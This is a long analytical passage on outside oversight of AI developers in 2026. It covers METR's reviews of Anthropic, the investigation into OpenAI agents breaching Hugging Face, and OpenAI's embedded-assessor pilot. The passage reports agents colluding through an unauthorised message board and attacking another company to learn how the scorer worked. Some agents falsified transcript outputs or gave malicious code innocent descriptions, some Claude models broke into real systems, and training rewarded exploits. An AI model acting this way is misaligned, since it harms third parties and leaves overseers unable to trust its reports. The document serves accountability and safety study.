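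METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a high level of access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

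| METR publication | The companies' rights over it | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Review, March 2026 | Redaction, and a veto over publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approval of their own non-public information only | Removed some supporting details |
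| Review, October 2026 | Redaction, and a veto over publication | No redactions; minor wording and clarifications after feedback |
| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

An auditor who has read only a draft risk report knows few secrets, so there is little to cut from the auditor's published review. An auditor who has worked with a company's internal data may find that the best evidence about risk is also the information a competitor would most want. The speed of Anthropic's research is an extreme case, because explaining why it has accelerated could help a competitor speed up too. Reporting how often a model deceived its users would usually reveal less to competitors.

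Anthropic does not seem to have used its rights to suppress unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The harsh October verdict also appeared without redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

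### What a comment on redactions can tell a reader

Under the November terms, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Such a table at least lets readers separate conclusions based on public facts from those they must take on METR's word. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

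METR's comments on redactions address the suspicion that a company has cut something merely because it is embarrassing. In its October review, METR also said which way the redacted evidence pointed. But readers cannot use these comments to check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. This matters less when the evidence is clear, because readers then need only trust METR's honesty. In November, however, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it, so readers also had to trust METR's judgment.

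Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this dependence on judgment that outsiders cannot examine. She argues that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" are premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. In Cotra's view, the field cannot develop standards while the evidence stays hidden.

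Her argument is strongest for test methods and results, which other researchers could criticise and improve. It is weaker for details that would let a competitor copy a training method or an attacker defeat a safeguard. For example, developers could publish much more about how they count incidents while keeping their training methods confidential.

Other critics doubt METR's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and added that METR had only about 35 employees. METR does not take cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It had itself disclosed that some of its staff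 had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' employees.

METR's record counts against the suggestion that it only gives the appearance of oversight. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, while it depended on the company for access, and its reviewers did so again in October. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR works inside Anthropic only by invitation. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report's summary commented that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

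A second auditor with the same access could test METR's judgment without making more evidence public, much as commercial firms review the work of the Pentagon's auditors. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic could let another qualified team read the redacted evidence behind the November assessment and publish its own conclusion before seeing METR's reasoning. If the two teams disagreed, readers would learn that the conclusion depended heavily on who reviewed the evidence.

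## Outside investigations of AI agent incidents

Investigators of an incident have to explain why a model misbehaved and whether it could happen again, whereas reviewers of a risk report have to judge whether a model might misbehave. In 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days to study a break-in by its agents, and Anthropic promised METR at least eight weeks to study four of its own incidents.

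### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved its success. Many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve through the specified flaw. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, although OpenAI meant them to work alone.

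*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

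### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR proposed terms for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

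OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on July 29. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, and whether they hid their actions or collaborated. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also asked whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

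The original plan gave the investigators two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI gave them more transcripts when they asked, but the full set of messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August.

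On the second visit, the investigators tested how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts, which by then numbered about 285. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With these, the investigators found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages.

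This test worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Similarly, a defence contractor's financial statements can reveal something missing from its bills.

The fuller set also changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The researchers had also mistaken "PHASEONE" in the messages for a project stage, when it usually referred to an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

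### What the investigators established

OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running such a check. A developer that accepted the first explanation might protect the answers better and leave the scoring system exposed.

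The investigators could study the agents' motives because OpenAI gave them the raw chains of thought. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. A search for agents that had considered warning a human found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had faked the recorded output of commands. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, it was about fooling the scorer, not people. But the investigators also found agents trying to deceive people, for example by attaching innocent descriptions to malicious code changes.

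### What they could not establish

The gaps in the investigation had several causes, and deeper access would not have closed all of them.

| Open question | What prevented an answer |
|---|---|
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The agreed questions excluded it, and the investigators could not run the main model |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | The agreed questions excluded it |
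| Was the incident part of a wider pattern? | The agreed questions excluded it, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May |
| What did agents write to each other before July 6? | OpenAI replaced the software store that day, which erased the messages |
| Did any agent falsify its transcript more extensively? | Successful falsification might leave no trace, and many transcripts had small gaps |
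| Will OpenAI's fixes work? | The agreed questions excluded it |

OpenAI itself addressed the question about training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's investigation found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program used a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and earned the reward.

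OpenAI's 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on the same day as the outside report and covered the events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In it, OpenAI says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. One OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed instructions from strangers on a message board, but they could not pursue this either.

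The investigators were also short of time. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. Of their twelve automated searches, they did not have time to study much of the output from the two that covered joint projects and team structures.

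GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A model from another developer would have had no part in the incident, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its agents' reasoning. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own servers would avoid that problem, but it would have to be capable enough to do the analysis.

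### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI gave reasons for several of the limits. It started the investigation period on June 26, when a model first gained administrator access to the software store, and ended it on July 13, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that after the incident it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model "from research access", so its own researchers could not use it either.

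Cutting off access to a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible first response. That restriction is a weaker reason for refusing all later experiments, because OpenAI could have run the model on an isolated machine and let the investigators choose the prompts. Some critics saw no good reason to keep even OpenAI's own researchers from using the model permanently.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

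Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that how much authority auditors should have remains unsettled, even after a serious incident. They point to the small team, the short visits, the fixed questions, the missing model and the company's right to redact the report, and note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. Other critics argued that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can delete parts of it and refuse to invite the investigators back.

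The investigators partly conceded this, writing that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. But they stood by their substantive claims, and the published report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. OpenAI probably influenced the report more by limiting the questions it covered than by having passages removed.

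### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began searching its records for cases where its Claude models might have reached the internet during hacking exercises. It found three incidents the next day. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

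Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant set. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no further case of similar severity. The outside inquiry had therefore exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search before METR signed an agreement.

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, and Anthropic staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic could refuse an extension, but said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

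Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not mention redaction or METR's right to publish. If the terms match those of the November assessment described earlier, METR could state its conclusions but might be unable to show the evidence for them. If work began in September, the first eight weeks would have ended by early December, but METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents by then.

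Anthropic's analysis gives METR specific claims to check. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' writing alone did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. To test the models' statements, its researchers restarted them from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw.

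One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had abandoned its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so someone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated its restraint.

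### Preserving the evidence and following it

These experiments are possible only if the developer keeps the exact checkpoint that misbehaved. A routine audit can usually test the current model, but that model may no longer have the fault that an incident investigator needs to study. The fourth Anthropic incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so even the released version of Opus 4.6 could behave differently.

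The logs are easier to lose, because engineers closing a security hole may erase the evidence of how agents used it. OpenAI says no critical steps in the incident are missing from the period before July 6, but the investigators saw only one transcript from that time. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20. By then, agents had gained enough control over the software store to alter it. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. An access agreement could require a developer to copy the logs before making repairs and keep them until the investigation ends, as defence contractors must keep records until a dispute is resolved.

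A routine audit can often wait for complete files, but Hugging Face and other possible victims needed facts quickly. However, early accounts are more likely to be wrong. Anthropic published its first report within a week of finding the incidents and later withdrew its main explanation. The investigators at OpenAI would have missed the falsified transcripts if they had published after two days. A short first report on what happened, followed by a longer one on the causes, would give victims facts quickly and leave time to check the explanation, provided that the developer commits to the second report before seeing the first.

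An incident also raises questions that nobody could have listed beforehand. OpenAI was generous with additional data once the investigators explained what they lacked, but the seven questions stayed the same. When a researcher mentioned that training had encouraged collaboration, the investigators should have been able to ask for the relevant training records. A better agreement would let investigators add questions as they learn more and publish any questions the developer refuses, and it would require the developer to explain each refusal in writing.

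## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to an agreed list of questions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised much more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to pace the development of frontier models, starting with embedded evaluators, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months, on its own systems. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

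Both companies also promised freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Employees can ask a colleague why a training run failed or search old messages for a test result, but they can't publish what they learn. The two chief executives were offering evaluators this access, which academics don't have, together with an academic's freedom to publish.

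OpenAI's earlier terms were much tighter. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups tested early checkpoints before a release, and several could read GPT-5's raw chain of thought. OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever they wanted to publish, checking it for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contract excerpts class the assessor's own work, the outputs of unreleased models, and the contract's terms as confidential, so an assessor who signed such a contract needed OpenAI's permission even to disclose its restrictions.

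Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that deeper access was necessary. It said that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the developer's staff are using might also poison its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and an outsider can't discover this by testing the model.

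### What evaluators asked for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, both of which later reached agreements with OpenAI. The letter asks companies to admit evaluators, so the evaluators who signed it stand to gain, but they also know from experience which restrictions hinder their work.

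The signatories wanted evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company they assess, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. They wanted each company to host several such organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Evaluators would have full editorial control and prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. The company could redact their reports only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits would let evaluators reach unflattering conclusions without fear.

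The letter is more precise about access than Altman's pledge, in which "employee-like" could describe what a new member of the sales team can see. The signatories asked for the systems, data, tools and rooms available to senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also asked for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. If OpenAI's own safety researchers can search the company's internal messages when they investigate a model, an outside evaluator should be able to as well.

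The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. Early adopters include METR, in its Frontier Risk Report, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. A shared standard helps readers compare audits. If two reports describe the company's redaction rights under the same heading, a reader can quickly see which assessor had more freedom.

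In its principles, Apollo Research proposed that evaluators organise an assessment around a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. If a developer claims that its monitors cover every internal agent, for instance, the list of agents and the monitoring logs are plainly relevant, so the developer would find it harder to withhold them. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if developers ignored the findings when deciding what to build.

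GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by a research organisation that studies AI governance, examines seven questions that the parties have to settle:

- **Scope:** which risks and systems the assessors examine.
- **Information gathering:** how they obtain evidence from systems, documents and staff.
- **Duration:** how long they stay.
- **Timing:** when in a model's development they work.
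- **Terms of engagement:** the conditions that bind the two sides.
- **Disclosure:** what the assessors tell the public.
- **Escalation:** where they take a serious concern.

The answers affect one another. For example, an assessor who arrives after a training run has ended can read its logs but can no longer ask the developer to save extra checkpoints, so arriving late limits the information available even if the other terms are generous. GovAI recommended continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. It wanted developers to start immediately with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and model alignment.

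### The dispute over publication

By October, the companies and the evaluators were arguing over what "editorial independence" would mean in practice. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that people working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

That worry is reasonable, because the field is small and people move between evaluators and developers. For instance, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before working on alignment at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Researchers who make such moves still remember the training methods they have seen, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

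The negotiators discussed having the companies' employees watch the embedded teams at work. An observer might notice an assessor copying details of a training method unrelated to the assessment. But the observer would also hear which questions the assessors asked and which colleagues gave awkward answers. An employee with doubts about a safety test would probably say less with an observer in the room.

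Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but few people have the necessary skills. If the rule applied to whole organisations, it would also prevent comparisons between developers. METR has since agreed to work inside OpenAI while still working inside Anthropic, so if the companies adopted such a rule, it presumably applies only to individuals.

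The hardest problem is that the evidence an evaluator needs may also be valuable to a competitor, as another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Suppose a new way of scoring answers makes a model much better at programming but also teaches it to hide its mistakes. Other developers need to know about the danger, but an evaluator could hardly explain it without describing the scoring method. A warning without those details would protect the method but leave other researchers unable to check the finding.

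OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this as one of seven principles the company set out in September. Security researchers commonly give companies such a delay, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is riskier for alignment, because a developer that learns its model lies in a certain test can train the model to pass that test, and the lying may continue elsewhere. After the fix, the assessor would need to examine the model again with new tests the developer had not seen.

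### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's account of its agreement and on the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data; test results; records of interventions in training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; researchers who can explain the context |
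| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints from the run; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe |
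| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own software |

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Transluce's staff have six weeks for their pilot, starting in early December. GovAI recommended continuous assessment, which neither arrangement provides, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

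Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and follow up what it finds with further searches and experiments. Reinforcement learning is also a sensible place to look. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing the monitoring. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring.

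Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help with debugging may well make the models safer, but it is not an independent check on the result, because Goodfire will be helping to improve the training that an auditor would have to judge.

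Since 2025, OpenAI's stated policy has been to offer every outside assessor compensation that never depends on the results. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and a workspace. METR also takes no cash from AI companies.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are fair grounds for rejection, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

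If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first complains to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is close to the board contact that the open letter requested, but every stage of the appeal is within OpenAI or its foundation. By contrast, a bank that cannot inspect its software supplier can turn to a public supervisor, which has no reason to protect the supplier.

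The agreement is a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contracts in some respects, but not in all of them.

| Term | The open letter | OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Transluce's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | The evaluator has full editorial control | OpenAI approves each publication | Transluce has editorial control, subject to the limits below |
| Grounds for redaction | Critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety | Any confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
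| Results on unreleased models | No separate restriction | Confidential until release, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise | Transluce may not publish them |
| Conditions of the work | Public | Confidential | Transluce may describe them |

The phrase "other non-public information" could cover nearly everything Transluce learns at OpenAI, because Transluce goes there to see what the public cannot. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but Apollo may struggle to enforce it, because most embarrassing evidence is also confidential and OpenAI could cite confidentiality alone.

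### Findings on unreleased models

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes some of the most important evidence from Transluce's public report. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. At that stage, it may be more capable than anything on sale, and its faults may be less well known. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce had found early signs of that behaviour under its current terms, it could have told OpenAI but not the public.

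OpenAI has a commercial reason for the rule, since results from an unreleased model may reveal what the company will sell next. Delaying publication until the model's release would protect most of that interest. OpenAI's 2025 contracts worked this way, because a model counted as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date. But some research models are never released, so an agreement would also need a fixed date after which assessors could publish.

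Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its full, unredacted findings, so the committee should hear about any internal model that deceives its users. OpenAI and its foundation will decide whether the public learns what the committee did in response.

### Facts that assessors learn from employees

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

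If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down a training run, Apollo would first look for a gap in the monitoring logs. If the logs showed the gap, Apollo would no longer depend on the engineer's word, although OpenAI could still ask it to redact the evidence. If the logs for that week no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what happened.

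The rule has some advantages. Employees can be mistaken, especially about another team's work, and a request for attestation gives the company a chance to correct them. It also makes the company responsible for the answer, so OpenAI would have to make a false statement to hide a problem. METR's written checklist at Anthropic had a similar effect in 2025.

But attestation gives OpenAI a veto over any fact that only its employees can supply. If the monitor had been off for a week, for example, readers might learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something relevant to the monitoring. They could not tell whether the company was protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing mistake. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by attesting to something more general, such as that monitoring had lapsed during one training run, without describing the run.

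Assessors therefore need the right to explain such limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a large change from the 2025 contracts, which made even their own terms confidential. When assessors disclose what they could not examine, as auditors do when records are unavailable, readers know not to assume that the missing evidence was favourable.

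OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to freely, and puts them on a list. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps if Apollo already knows whom it needs to speak to, but it does much less for an employee who has noticed a problem and wants to tell an assessor before telling a manager.

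### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees had a recent reason to be careful. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

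The three dispute this. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.

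The other two cases have less to do with auditors. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors, and according to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, the IT department failed to remove this access when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article about models that would be harder to monitor.

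The two accounts conflict over whether the researchers broke the rules, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the question. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to an auditor, if the rules are clear. But an embedded assessment depends on people in Korbak's position, who know which files matter and can explain them to outsiders. If they believe that sending one message too many could get them fired, they will probably answer only the exact question asked, and assessors will miss things they did not know to ask about.

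An approved list may help here, because the people on it have clear permission to talk, while other employees have to guess whether they do. The open letter's signatories asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but not the employees who speak to them. An access agreement could help protect these employees by stating that answering an assessor's questions within the agreed scope does not breach their duty of confidentiality. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for a similar clear statement of how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

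They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI did include METR in the pilot five weeks later, but the amount of access was soon in dispute.

### Short of employee-like access

Transluce stated from the start that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", although it had just negotiated the terms and hoped for better ones the next year. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary invitation to them, but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a different agreement, the White House Accord, and had not mentioned the pledge.

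Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages are useful to an auditor because people write them before anyone has decided on an official account. Full access would also expose much that is unrelated to alignment, including personal matters and future products, so a developer might reasonably offer a search limited to certain channels and dates instead.

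OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances for frontier models, said the assessors had deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Her description can be accurate for the items on the list, and the critics can still be right that the list is short. An employee can usually follow a lead from one system to another, whereas Transluce has to ask OpenAI each time it needs something new.

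In early December, the disagreement extended to Apollo's own assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued.

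Chen's use of "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to grant more access later. But OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models" in its announcement for the first stage alone, which is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. At least one of those claims concerns what models have done during internal use, which training records from a single model could not settle. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

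The word "selected" causes much of the trouble because it lets OpenAI decide after the announcement how much it has promised. The parties could have listed the models, training runs and types of record in the agreement, and published at least the number of each. Meinke's complaint shows that Apollo's right to discuss the limits on its work has some effect, since the public learned of the problem within three weeks of the announcement. But Chen's reply suggests that using this right can strain the relationship that further access depends on.

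### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic has given outsiders deeper access than this. Its arrangement with METR, described earlier, offers what the company calls employee-like access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment.

An assessor at Anthropic may therefore see more than an assessor at OpenAI and still be unable to show readers why it reached its conclusion. OpenAI's pilot has produced no reports yet, so it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will redact less than Anthropic. The pilot will be a useful comparison because Transluce is examining alignment tests, which should contain fewer valuable secrets than the research methods METR studied at Anthropic, and heavy redaction would therefore be harder to justify.

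The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also credits Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft with calling for embedded outside organisations in September. Google and Meta had already opened their internal models to METR for the Frontier Risk Report. Such statements of support do not commit a developer to any particular access, and a developer that lets in no outside assessors avoids the risk of leaks or a critical report.

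OpenAI has nevertheless used outside assessment to argue against putting the government in charge. According to Faisal, the company argues that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. The government may well lack the expertise today, but Apollo has it and still had to argue in public about what it could see. A legal right to inspect would have given Apollo a stronger position.

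## Testing a model without handing over its weights

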